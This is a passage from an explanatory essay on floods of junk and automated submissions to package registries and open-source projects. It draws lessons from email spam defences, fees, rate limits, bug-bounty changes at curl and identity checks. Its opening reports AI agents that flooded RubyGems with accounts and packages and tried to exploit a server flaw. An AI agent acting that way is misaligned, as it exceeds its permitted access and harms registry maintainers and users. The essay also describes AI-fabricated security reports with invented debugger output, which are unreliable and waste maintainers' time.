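A prompt warning from OpenAI would have helped RubyGems, which could see only accounts and packages. OpenAI was running the agents and could have stopped them. It could also have identified their accounts, saving RubyGems some of the clean-up, and explained what the agents were doing, which would have answered Mensfeld's worry about a hidden attack.

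The server flaw is the strongest reason to think OpenAI's silence mattered. RubyGems fixed the flaw in July, more than two months after the agents tried to exploit it, and only because someone discovered it independently. If OpenAI had reported the attempt in May, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw before anyone else found it.

Anthropic did better with its PyPI package, disclosing the incident 12 days after the upload. But its post did not name the package, mlflow-ui, so people who had installed it could not tell from the post that they were affected.

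Developers that let agents use the internet should at least keep a record of what those agents publish and tell the registry promptly when something goes wrong. Usually only the developer can connect hundreds of separate accounts to one source. These requirements would be less effective for people who run freely downloadable models on their own machines, because they may keep no logs and the registry may be unable to identify them.

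## What did the fight against email spam teach?

Email had a flooding problem long before package registries did. Anyone can write to anyone else, sending a message costs almost nothing, and the recipient has to sort what arrives. In 2008 spammers sent an estimated 120 billion messages a day, according to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), a study of how much spam earns. Spam persists, but most people can now use their inboxes without thinking much about it.

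### Blocklists

The first widespread defence against spam was a list of machines to block. In 1997 two software engineers, Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, began listing the IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet) that had sent them spam, according to Levine's *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (2010). Networks that used the list blocked all traffic from those addresses. A colleague, Eric Ziegast, thought this went too far, and in October 1997 he found a way to block only their email, as Vixie recalled in a mailing-list post, *History Question* (2008).

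Ziegast put the list into the Domain Name System, which computers already used to find the IP address behind a website's name. When a machine tries to deliver mail, the receiving server looks up the machine's IP address in the list. If the address is listed, the server can refuse the connection without reading the message. A lookup takes very little effort, and any number of servers can share one list.

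The drawback is that a server's owner has to trust whoever runs the list. Levine describes operators who shut down their lists by adding every address on the internet, so any server still relying on one would have rejected all its mail.

Blocklists seem to have worked. Kanich and colleagues watched a list that held four to six million addresses at a time, and found that most mail domains accepted less spam from a machine after its address was listed. Some of the drop may have come from other defences that had begun to recognise the same spam. Spammers responded by sending through botnets, networks of other people's infected computers whose addresses weren't on the blocklists.

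### Filters that learn from words

Other defences examined the message itself. Early filters used hand-written rules, and simple ones worked surprisingly well. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham reported that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in one collection and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the good mail. But the last few percent of spam were hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more good mail. Graham considered flagging good mail about ten times worse for most users than letting spam through.

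Graham's alternative was a Bayesian filter, which learns from examples how strongly each word suggests spam. It counts how often each word occurs in a pile of spam and a pile of good mail, about 4,000 messages each in Graham's case. Occurrences in good mail count double, which makes the filter less likely to mark good mail as spam. If the piles are the same size and a word occurs s times in the spam and g times in the good mail, its spam probability is s/(s + 2g). With invented counts of 194 in the spam and 3 in the good mail, the probability is 194/200, or 0.97.

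The filter then combines the words in a new message. In Graham's mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message with both words and no other evidence, the calculation is:

(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9603 / 0.9606 ≈ 0.9997

The message is therefore 99.97% likely to be spam, assuming that the words are independent evidence and that spam and good mail are equally common.

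Words typical of legitimate mail lower a message's spam probability. Graham often received mail about the programming language Lisp, and no spam ever mentioned it, so his filter gave "Lisp" a spam probability of 0.01. Adding "Lisp" to the message above lowers its spam probability to 97%, and adding a second such word lowers it to about 25%, below the 90% at which the filter treated a message as spam. The real filter used the 15 most telling words in each message.

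Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than five spam messages in 1,000 and lost no good mail. But the test covered only one programmer's mail, and a programmer's vocabulary is unusually easy to tell apart from a spammer's. Graham's *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes two earlier papers on the same idea, both from 1998. The better of their two filters caught 92% of spam but wrongly flagged 1.16% of good mail, or about 12 messages in every 1,000.

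Spammers adapted by misspelling telltale words and making each message slightly different. Graham proposed giving every reader two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. Each click adds the message to that reader's collection of ordinary mail or spam, so the filter soon learns new misspellings. A misspelling is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling because hardly anyone but spammers uses it. Each reader's filter also has different probabilities, so a message written to get past one may not get past another.

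By 2008 the big webmail services were very good at filtering spam. Kanich and colleagues also had one spam campaign sent to test accounts. About one message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The researchers caution against ranking the services based on a single campaign.

### Who sent it, and what they sent before

The original design of email let senders put anyone's address in the "from" line. Three standards now make this harder to exploit. SPF lets a domain's owner publish a list of the machines that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature that the receiving server can check. With DMARC, the owner can tell receivers to reject mail that fails these checks, treat it as suspicious or do nothing.

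Many domain owners publish a DMARC policy that asks receivers to do nothing about mail that fails its checks. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) surveyed the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found that 458,467 had a DMARC policy, but only 46.9% of those policies asked receivers to act on all the mail that failed. Berezin, who works for an email marketing firm, says that Google and Yahoo drove adoption in 2024 by requiring bulk senders to have a policy, but they did not require a strict one, and many senders did the minimum. If a registry required publishers to sign their packages, many of them might also do only the minimum.

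Authentication also doesn't show whether anyone wants the message, since a spammer can register a domain and sign mail from it correctly. It is most useful when combined with reputation. Large providers score senders by how their earlier mail fared, such as how often people marked it as spam, and authentication makes it harder for a spammer to benefit from another sender's good score. A provider with hundreds of millions of users can learn about a new spammer from the first few who complain and protect the rest, while a small provider has far less data to learn from.

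### What spam earned

Graham expected that if filters cut the number of replies to spam far enough, sending it would become unprofitable. Filters put this pressure on spammers without requiring extra work from honest senders, whereas proof of work would make every sender's computer perform a demanding calculation.

Kanich and colleagues measured how many people responded to spam by infiltrating a botnet called Storm. Its owners passed their orders to the infected machines through intermediary computers. The researchers ran eight of these intermediaries and changed the links in the spam that passed through, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' online pharmacy. Visitors who tried to check out got an error message, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale.

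Over 26 days the machines tried to send 347.6 million pharmacy messages. About 82.7 million reached a mail server, 10,522 led to a website visit and 28 led to an attempted purchase, or about one for every 12 million messages. Those purchases would have totaled $2,731.88.

The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put its total pharmacy sales at around $7,000 a day. Hiring someone else to send the messages they saw would have cost more than $25,000 at the going rate of just under $80 per million, roughly ten times what those messages would have earned. The campaign was therefore probably profitable only because the spammers owned the botnet. The study covers one botnet and 28 attempted purchases, none of them completed, and the researchers warn against applying its rate of sales per message elsewhere. Still, it suggests that this spammer's profits were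 thin enough for a better defence to threaten them.

Storm also sent about 122 million messages meant to trick people into running malware, and 541 people ran the harmless program the researchers had substituted. That is about one for every 230,000 messages, more than 50 times the success rate of the pharmacy spam.

### Three banks

Spam can also be made unprofitable by attacking other parts of the business. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part that spammers would find hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and followed them to shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They then attempted 120 purchases. Card records for the 76 that were authorised showed which banks were taking the money.

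Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised them. A seller who lost a domain name could buy another for less than a dollar, and thousands of companies could host a website. Replacing a bank took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such a customer. Levchenko and colleagues kept buying for another four months and found that many sellers had switched banks, but only one new bank had appeared. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain kinds of payment to these banks.

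Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing the three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. But Krebs on Security (2012) reported that a complaint to Visa or MasterCard could expose a seller's bank to escalating fines, and that sellers' accounts named in complaints generally fell out of use within a month.

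On npm, the closest equivalent to the three banks is the Tea protocol, whose tokens the IndonesianFoods publishers probably wanted. Disrupting payments helps less against packages that steal passwords, and it doesn't help against the agents on RubyGems, which had nothing to sell.

### Where registries differ from email

In some ways registries are easier to defend than email. Email server owners had to pool what they knew in blocklists because no single organisation sees all email. A registry sees every submission and can compare a new package with all the existing ones, remove a bad one for everybody and, as RubyGems did, stop accepting new accounts. But npm was slow to use these powers against the near-identical IndonesianFoods packages.

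Filtering mistakes do more damage on a registry than in email. If a mail filter hides a good message, one person misses it and can usually find it in the spam folder, though Graham worried that better filters would make people stop looking there. Each person can also correct their own filter, so two people who disagree about whether a newsletter is spam can both get what they want. A registry publishes one copy of a package for everyone. If it wrongly removes a popular one, installs can fail for anybody whose software depends on it, including people who don't know that it does. Even a quarantine does some of this damage until somebody lifts it.

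Even a small error rate would therefore be hard to tolerate. npm receives more than 30,000 packages a day. A scanner that wrongly flagged 1.16% of them, the error rate of the better 1998 spam filter, would flag about 350 harmless packages daily.

Registries also get less help from their users. Most people recognise spam at a glance and can correct a mail filter's mistake with a click. Someone who installs a malicious package may never notice anything wrong, so registries have no equivalent of that click. Junk also takes longer to review than spam takes to delete. A million people who each spend a second deleting spam lose about 278 hours in total, and maintainers would lose as much time to about 1,100 junk pull requests at 15 minutes each.

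Most spam has to sell something and junk contributions don't, which may be the biggest difference between them. Graham's case for filters depends on the sales pitch, because a spammer can disguise it only so far before it stops working. A person who wants a pull request on their CV needs it to look like any other pull request, and language models are good at producing those. Filters that look for unusual wording will probably be much weaker against this kind of junk than they were against adverts for pills.

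### The price email paid

Anyone may still run a mail server, but getting other servers to accept its mail can be hard. A reader who runs two small servers for family commented under Berezin's article that Google usually marked their mail as spam and that Hotmail said the servers were on a blocklist. Berezin replied that such a blocklist is almost always Microsoft's internal one, and that removal requests sometimes get no answer. This is one person's experience, though Berezin says anyone who has recently set up a new server and tried to send mail at scale will know the problem.

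Among popular domains that received mail, the share running their own mail servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, according to Berezin. By then, Google received the mail for 21.8% and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next largest provider, Proofpoint, had 1.9%. The older figures come from a different list of popular sites, which may explain some of the change.

*Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) also found that a handful of providers grew more dominant between 2017 and 2021. Its figures for popular domains were 28.5% for Google and 10.8% for Microsoft, as quoted in *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024). The two companies' combined share is just under 40% in both studies, but the studies chose domains and identified providers differently, so comparing them can't show whether that share has grown since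 2021.

Spam is unlikely to be the only reason organisations hand over their email to large providers. Running a server is also work, and none of these studies separates the two reasons. But reputation systems favour large, established senders, and a small operator whose mail often fails to arrive has a good reason to give up and pay Google or Microsoft.

The large providers can then make decisions for everybody else. Google and Yahoo's rules led many domains to adopt DMARC, and encryption similarly depends on the providers. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026) measured which domains could receive mail using a newer form of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Google served about 87% of those that could. More than 100,000 domains that relied on Microsoft showed no sign of supporting it.

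Package registries are already centralised, so they have less of this kind of independence to lose. But a newcomer to a registry, like the owner of a new mail server, has no history to distinguish them from a spammer who has just opened an account.

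## Can charging for submissions, or ending rewards, deter a flood?

People who submit junk for gain will keep doing so as long as the average submission brings in more than it costs them. If a submission costs c to produce and send, and has a chance q of earning a reward R, which need not be money, it is worth sending whenever q × R is greater than c. Because c is now close to zero for many kinds of work, even a tiny chance of a reward can make junk worthwhile.

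A registry or project can raise c by imposing a friction cost, meaning any money, time, computing or effort a submitter must spend before a submission is accepted. It can also make the reward smaller or harder to get.

### Paying with computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making people spend computing time on each email they send. Before sending a message, the computer would have to solve a puzzle whose answer takes a while to find but almost no time to check, a method now known as proof of work. A few seconds per message would hardly bother someone who writes a dozen emails a day, but a spammer sending millions would run out of computing time.

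The best-known version is Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length number that nobody can predict without running the function. The sender's computer writes a line of text containing the recipient's address, the time and a number it can change freely. It hashes the line and checks whether the result, in binary, starts with enough zeros. If not, it changes the number and tries again.

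Each extra zero doubles the average number of tries, so a puzzle that requires 20 zeros takes about a million (2²⁰). The recipient needs only one try to check the answer. Because the line includes the address and the time, a spammer can't use one solution for many recipients or save solutions for later.

The difficulty is deciding how hard to make the puzzle. Laurie and Clayton, in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work* (2004), estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists. They then calculated how few messages a spammer's computer would have to be limited to for spam to stop being a problem.

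Laurie and Clayton based their first estimate on profit. A spammer's machine cost about $1 a day to run, and the spammer might want another $1 a day in income. Spammers had once charged advertisers 0.1 cents per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return if spam became harder to send. At that price, 2,000 messages bring in $2. Each puzzle therefore has to take 43 seconds to limit a machine to 2,000 messages a day (86,400 seconds in a day, divided by 2,000).

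A limit of 2,000 is 33 times what the average computer sent. But spammers would buy fast machines, and the best hardware solved even the fairest puzzles then available four times faster than the worst, which reduces the margin to about eight times.

The second estimate assumed that spammers would steal computing time rather than buy it. If they controlled a million infected computers, cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would require limiting each one to 250 messages a day, only about four times the average. Each puzzle would then take nearly six minutes.

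Laurie and Clayton compared these margins with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Most sent fewer than 60 emails a day, but 1.6% sent more than four times that number and 0.6% more than eight times. The hourly figures were worse, because many people switch on a computer, send a batch of mail and switch it off. The puzzles would have delayed 5% to 13% of customers. A puzzle hard enough to stop spammers would therefore also have stopped many honest people.

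Back objected that a sender could do the proof of work only when writing to somebody for the first time. In a mailing-list reply, *Proof-of-work analysis*, Laurie (2004) accepted that this might change the calculations but said it would bring "lots of complications". That was fair, though email ended up with a complicated mixture of filters, blocklists and reputation scores anyway. Charging money would have avoided the problem of stolen computing time, but Laurie and Clayton estimated that a cent per legitimate email would have come to $91 billion a year.

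### The puzzle returns

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against AI crawlers, which download web pages in bulk to train or inform AI models. Anubis, a free tool by the programmer Xe Iaso, makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-like puzzle before a website loads. Many open-source projects adopted it because crawlers were overloading their servers.

The security researcher Tavis Ormandy objected that the puzzle was far too easy to burden a crawler. He counted about 11,500 sites using Anubis, each asking for roughly 65,000 hashes. One machine computing two million hashes a second, a modest rate, could solve a puzzle for all of them in about six minutes. Codeberg, a non-profit that hosts open-source code, reported in August 2025 that crawlers had begun solving the puzzles.

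Anubis nevertheless helped many sites for a time, probably because the crawlers visiting them were too crude to run its puzzle. If so, it worked more by screening out those crawlers than by raising the cost of crawling. That screening stops working once enough crawlers can run the puzzle, and making the puzzle harder would mostly slow down people with old phones.

### A minute of computing or a dollar

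Proof of work should suit registries better than it suited email, because flooders stand out more by volume. An ordinary author might publish a few packages a year, while some accounts in the IndonesianFoods campaign on npm had more than 5,000. A puzzle that took a minute, or even ten, would barely inconvenience the ordinary author.

The puzzle would barely inconvenience the flooder either, because computing is cheap. If npm had required one minute of computing for each of the 43,000 packages that Endor Labs counted in that campaign, the whole flood would have needed 717 hours of computing. Assuming a processor costs $0.04 an hour to rent, that comes to about $29. One processor would take 30 days, but 30 processors could finish in a day for the same price. The puzzle would have to run for 25 hours to add even a dollar per package.

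A fee of $1 per package would have added $43,000 to the token farmers' costs, which might well have deterred them, since the tokens' value was uncertain. The fee would do much less to deter malware. The attackers behind the August 2026 campaign on npm would have paid $789 for the 789 packages that Socket counted, and a single stolen password or crypto wallet can be worth more than that.

Even a one-dollar fee would keep some honest people out. Teenagers often have no bank card, cards from some countries don't work abroad, and sanctions stop some people from paying American companies. Others publish under a pseudonym and would rather not leave a payment record. And because people who give away a small library get nothing back for the fee, some won't go to the trouble of paying it.

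The effect of a fee also depends on whether it applies to every release or only to new package names. On PyPI, the project that released 389 versions in one day in March 2026 would have owed $389 at $1 per release. Charging only for new names would spare projects that publish updates automatically.

App stores usually charge per developer rather than per submission. Google charges a one-time $25 to publish on its Play store, Apple charges $99 a year, and the Chrome Web Store, which distributes browser extensions, charges a one-time $5. A single account can publish many items, though, so the fee per item may be tiny. OpenSourceMalware traced 86,583 IndonesianFoods packages to 60 accounts. At $25 each, the accounts would have cost $1,500, or less than two cents per package.

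### Rate limits and CAPTCHAs

A registration fee is far more effective when each account can publish only a limited amount. If each account could create only ten packages, publishing 43,000 packages would take 4,300 accounts, and a $25 fee per account would total $107,500. The limit would affect very few hobbyists.

Rate limits are also useful without a fee. In October 2026, the data-transfer project curl cut the number of pull requests each contributor may have open at once to two, according to the newsletter *Daniel's week* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer (Stenberg, 2026). The rule applies whether or not contributors use AI, so maintainers don't have to guess whether AI wrote the code. It also gives contributors a reason to finish one change properly before starting another. arXiv also limits how much some authors may submit.

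People can often get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, which are usually free. Stenberg tried banning people who sent made-up security reports to curl, but a banned person could open a new account the next day, he said in a talk covered in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026). The attackers on npm in August 2026 published only a few packages from each account, which would have kept them under most limits.

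Websites have long used CAPTCHAs to make accounts harder to create in bulk. These are small tests, such as reading distorted letters, that are meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. But people can be paid to solve them, and *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) found services that already charged as little as $1 per thousand. At that price, a CAPTCHA on every one of the 43,000 packages would have added $43, about as much as the minute of computing.

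AI has since removed most of the difficulty that CAPTCHAs still posed for bots. Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, timed 1,400 people solving CAPTCHAs and compared them with published results for bots, which were generally faster and more accurate. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich solved all the image puzzles they tried from reCAPTCHAv2, one of Google's widely used CAPTCHAs. A CAPTCHA can still stop a crude script, but it is now more trouble for people than for a capable AI agent.

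### Making reporters bet on their reports

Fees are easier to justify where successful submissions earn money. Someone who reports a real flaw to a bug bounty program can expect a reward many times larger than the fee.

If the fee is f and the reward is R, a reporter can expect to profit only if their chance of being right is above f/R. curl paid an average of $1,220 for each confirmed flaw (Stenberg 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*), so with a $100 fee, a reporter would need a better than 8% chance, or about one in twelve. About one in six reports to curl used to be valid, so the average reporter would still have made money, but would have lost money once only one in 20 or 30 was valid.

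In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, suggests a deposit of about $100, which the project returns if the report was made in earnest, even if it was wrong. That is kinder to beginners than a fee, but somebody has to decide which reports were in earnest, and a language model can make almost anything sound sincere. Cohen accepts that a plain fee may be necessary if this leads to too many arguments.

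Two cryptocurrency projects now charge plain fees. To deter spam, Ethereum requires each reporter to destroy a small, non-refundable amount of its currency before submitting. In October 2026, Jump Crypto, which develops the Firedancer software for the Solana blockchain, announced a fee of one SOL (about $100), according to 吳 (2026), *AI垃圾訊息攪局 Jump Crypto對Firedancer漏洞報告開徵1 SOL提報費*. Jump Crypto also destroys the money, so it can't profit by rejecting good reports. Its new form limits reports to 3,000 characters, which cuts reading time.

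Jump Crypto introduced the fee after a month-long contest in the spring, in which 162 researchers sent 809 reports and found 127 distinct problems. The backlog peaked at 299 reports. Nearly half the valid reports were duplicates, and the new fee applies to duplicates too, so a researcher can report a real flaw and lose $100 because somebody else reported it first. This is more likely now that many people run similar AI tools on the same code.

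At the contest's rate of one distinct problem per 6.4 reports, researchers would pay about $640 in fees for each problem found. That is small compared with Firedancer's maximum reward of $300,000, but it would have been prohibitive for curl, where a minor flaw earned about $500. Jump Crypto also doubled its ordinary rewards until 20 November, and larger rewards attract weak reports as well as strong ones. Because both changes were made at once, it will be hard to judge the fee's effect from the number of reports.

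Fees like these suit people who already hold cryptocurrency and hope to win a lot of it. Most open-source projects pay nothing for bug reports, so if they introduced a fee, they would be charging people for giving unpaid help.

### When effort stops being a signal

Effort has an advantage over money and computing time as a deterrent, because it can be easier for good contributors than for bad ones. Someone who knows a project well can write a useful report in an hour, while a stranger might need a week, so reviewers used to be able to learn something about authors from their submissions. Stenberg called the time people used to put into reports "a built-in sort of balance" in RedMonk's interview *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*.

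The best measurement of what happens when AI removes that balance comes from the job market. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for small coding jobs by naming a price and writing a short proposal. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to measure how long the applicant spent on it.

Before language models, employers valued tailored proposals. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as cutting their bid by $26, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to care, because applicants with better-tailored proposals were more likely to complete the job. After language models spread, employers cared much less about tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether applicants would complete the job. Among proposals written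 with the job site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These estimates are based on data from before language models and don't describe what has happened on the site since. The finding that proposals stopped predicting success is more direct evidence.

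Employers on Freelancer.com can at least compare prices, and a bad hire affects only one small job. There are signs of a similar loss in open source, where maintainers have no prices to compare and have to read the work itself. Afroz and colleagues examined 294 widely used projects and found that in 2025 maintainers merged 18% fewer of the pull requests from one-time contributors than expected from the earlier trend. The contributions may have got worse, or maintainers may have become warier of strangers, and the figure can't show which.

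Projects can look for kinds of work that AI hasn't yet made easy, but fewer and fewer remain. A working demonstration of a security flaw used to be among the hardest parts of a report. According to Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, by October 2026 it took "just a prompt or two". curl now asks reporters, in its disclosure policy, to spend a few extra minutes explaining the problem briefly in their own words. This is reasonable to ask of people who want to help, but it won't deter others.

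### Hacktoberfest and the free T-shirt

If raising c is so hard, changing the reward may be easier. Hacktoberfest, an annual event run by the cloud company DigitalOcean, encourages people to contribute to open source. In 2020 it offered a T-shirt to the first 70,000 people who made four pull requests in October. Even without AI, maintainers soon had to close large numbers of worthless pull requests, many of which changed a word or two in a project's introduction.

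A pull request that year counted towards the T-shirt unless a maintainer marked it as spam or invalid, so people could earn one with junk that maintainers overlooked. Within days DigitalOcean changed the rules so that a pull request counted only if the project had chosen to take part and a maintainer had accepted it. The T-shirt was still on offer, but junk was much less likely to earn it. Most projects could also avoid the event by doing nothing.

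Paying only for accepted work doesn't always prevent a flood, however. curl's bug bounty paid only for confirmed flaws from the start and still attracted one. A small chance of a T-shirt isn't worth much effort, but curl offered up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, which can tempt people even at very long odds if submitting is free.

### The rise and fall of curl's bug bounty

curl began its bounty in April 2019 with HackerOne, a website that handles security reports. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports and confirmed 73 of them, or 15.4%, and had paid out $84,260, by Stenberg's count. An outside fund covered the rewards in the later years and gave curl an extra 20% on top. For curl, then, the expense of a junk report was entirely in people's time.

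The reports got worse in 2025. In May, one described an attack through a new web protocol and included what looked like a demonstration and debugger output. The supposedly flawed function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was invented. Stenberg admitted spending far too long on it. By early 2026, he thought only one report in 20 or 30 was valid.

With one report in 30 confirmed and $1,220 paid per confirmed flaw, the average report was still worth about $41 to its sender, far more than the price of asking a chatbot. Someone who pasted in a chatbot's answer unread had worse odds, but may not have known it. According to Brockmeier, Stenberg said that many people sincerely believe ChatGPT will find a security problem if they ask it for one.

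curl tried milder measures first. It asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Public shaming helped a little. Then in January 2026 seven reports arrived within 16 hours, none of them a real vulnerability, as described in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*. The program ended on 31 January. curl's notice blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

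Four days later Stenberg wrote that, judging by early figures, ending the bounty "may not make much difference". Someone at his talk had a project that had never paid for reports but had still seen a 600% increase in them. In March curl returned to HackerOne, which it had left when it ended the bounty, but still offered no rewards.

By April the junk had almost disappeared, but Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the rate of reports at about double that of 2025, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Between 15% and 16% of reports were now valid, as in 2024, and many more of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs. Nearly all the reporters seemed to be using AI.

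The reports to curl would have improved even if the bounty had stayed, because AI models were improving. Maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same pattern, which suggests a cause beyond curl.

On the other hand, some programs that still paid for reports kept receiving junk. Google stopped accepting reports about flaws in its own open-source products in October 2026, after a surge of AI-generated reports, many of them invalid, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Jump Crypto made the same complaint that month. This would make sense if money especially attracts careless reporters. But Google also objected to reports of low-impact bugs, as Keverenge (2026) explains in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, and curl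 might have counted some of those as useful. Ending curl's bounty probably improved the quality of its reports, but better models may explain most of the improvement.

The effect on volume is clearer. People kept sending reports after curl stopped paying for them, so most must want something else. Some surely want curl to be secure. Others may want public credit for finding a flaw in software that runs on billions of devices, or to show what their AI tool can do. Small rewards can bring similar prestige. The computer scientist Donald Knuth pays $2.56 for each new error that readers find in his books, and many people frame the cheque. Newsroom America reports that he paused submissions in November 2026 because readers with language models were sending reports faster than he could check them.

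### Too many good reports

By October 2026 curl was receiving about ten security reports a day at its busiest, which would mean 20 hours of work a day if each took two hours to check. According to Stenberg's slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), reports take from hours to days to assess, and better ones take longer. So finding each valid report takes more work than it did in 2024, even when the share of valid reports is back at its 2024 level, as it was in April. There are also far more reports, and curl's main maintainers all feel overloaded.

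Many of the reports describe real flaws, so curl can't ignore them. It decided to share the work. Since 26 October it has asked people to post minor and moderate flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them, and to keep only serious ones private. More than 90% of recent reports fell below the serious level. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit a flaw before users get the fix. He also expects each report to take as much work as before, but hopes more people will share that work.

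A fee would be a poor answer to a flood of mostly useful reports. In November curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code for flaws. curl had signed up for it, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, thought that other people with similar tools would probably have found the same problems. Five of the reports were real vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and four were no use. curl wanted to know about the 41 real problems, but it still had to find somebody to read the reports.

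## Would identity checks stop mass submission?

A limit on how much each account may publish works only if people can't keep opening new accounts. Using many accounts to pose as many people is called a Sybil attack, a term from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*. Douceur showed that, except under conditions no large system could meet, one party can always pose as several unless a trusted authority limits how many identities each party gets.

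### Why strangers can't prove they are different people

In a network with nobody in charge, a computer may receive messages from accounts it knows nothing about. Two accounts can convince it that they belong to different parties only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute.

The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest computer an honest user might have. Anyone with 100 times that computing power can then solve 100 puzzles in the same time and pass as 100 people. The gap between fast and slow computers caused the same problem for proof of work in email.

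Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. If newcomers take it one after another, an attacker can use the same computer for each false identity in turn and create as many as they like. A registry that accepts sign-ups all year can't arrange simultaneous tests. It also can't safely leave the testing to its members. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for them, an attacker who already has five identities can admit any number of others.

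Douceur was writing about peer-to-peer networks, which have no central operator. A package registry has one, so it can limit identities itself or rely on someone else to do it. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets only one identity. In practice, according to the survey, that takes a manual or in-person check, which may be expensive in a large system. Whoever issues the identities must also find and cancel any that are lost or stolen.

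### What each check proves

Most sites use checks that are much cheaper than in-person ones. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) reviews the common methods and proposes a new one, a credential that proves its holder is a distinct person without revealing who. The table ranks six checks, from weakest to strongest, by how well they limit the number of accounts one person can open.

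| Check | What it proves | What it doesn't prove | Burden on honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor login | The person logging in has a second key as well as the password | That they have only one account | Low |
| Email address | Someone could read mail at that address on the day of the check | That they don't have hundreds of other addresses | Very low |
| Phone number | Someone controls that number | That it is their only number | Low for most, but it makes people easier to track |
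| Payment card | A card company accepted someone as a customer | That each card belongs to a different person | High for people without a suitable card |
| Government document | A person with that name exists, if the document is genuine | That this person is the one using the account | High, because it reveals their name |
| Personhood credential | The holder has only one credential from that issuer | That the holder hasn't lent it to someone | Depends on what the issuer asks for |

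Two-factor login ranks last only because it was designed to make accounts harder to steal. It doesn't stop one person from setting it up on 200 accounts.

Government documents have become less reliable as proof of identity online. Many sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence, and Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI tools could already fake such pictures. An in-person check avoids that problem, but a hobbyist is unlikely to visit an office to publish a small library.

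### Email addresses at PyPI

Email verification, the simplest identity check, did not stop mass submission on PyPI. By 2024, PyPI required new users to verify an email address and blocked addresses from "disposable" services, which hand out temporary inboxes. It also used CAPTCHAs, two-factor login and rate limits. In June 2024, a one-day campaign still created more than 160 projects, using accounts with ordinary Outlook and Hotmail addresses. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) explains that it responded by banning both domains for new accounts. New users whose only address was with Microsoft's popular email service then had to get another one to register.

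A larger campaign followed in June 2025. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations*, somebody opened one account on 9 June, verified its address and set up two-factor login. They opened 46 more accounts in three hours on 11 June and 207 more in four hours on 24 June. Between 26 June and 11 July, the accounts published 1,525 projects, 740 of them on a single day. The accounts averaged about six projects each, so a limit of ten per account would have made little difference.

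The projects contained no code. PyPI's administrators found out about them on 8 July, almost two weeks after the first uploads, when a user reported that an AI model had recommended a project that didn't exist. They removed the projects, disabled the accounts and banned inbox.ru, the Russian email domain the accounts had used. They suspected the uploads were a rehearsal for an attack.

The security team at the company that owns inbox.ru had opened the accounts "to prevent possible abuse of external libraries for attacks on our systems", according to PyPI's *inbox.ru Domain Prohibition Follow-up* (2025). The team may have been claiming names before attackers could. The company apologised and promised to stop, and PyPI lifted the ban before the end of July.

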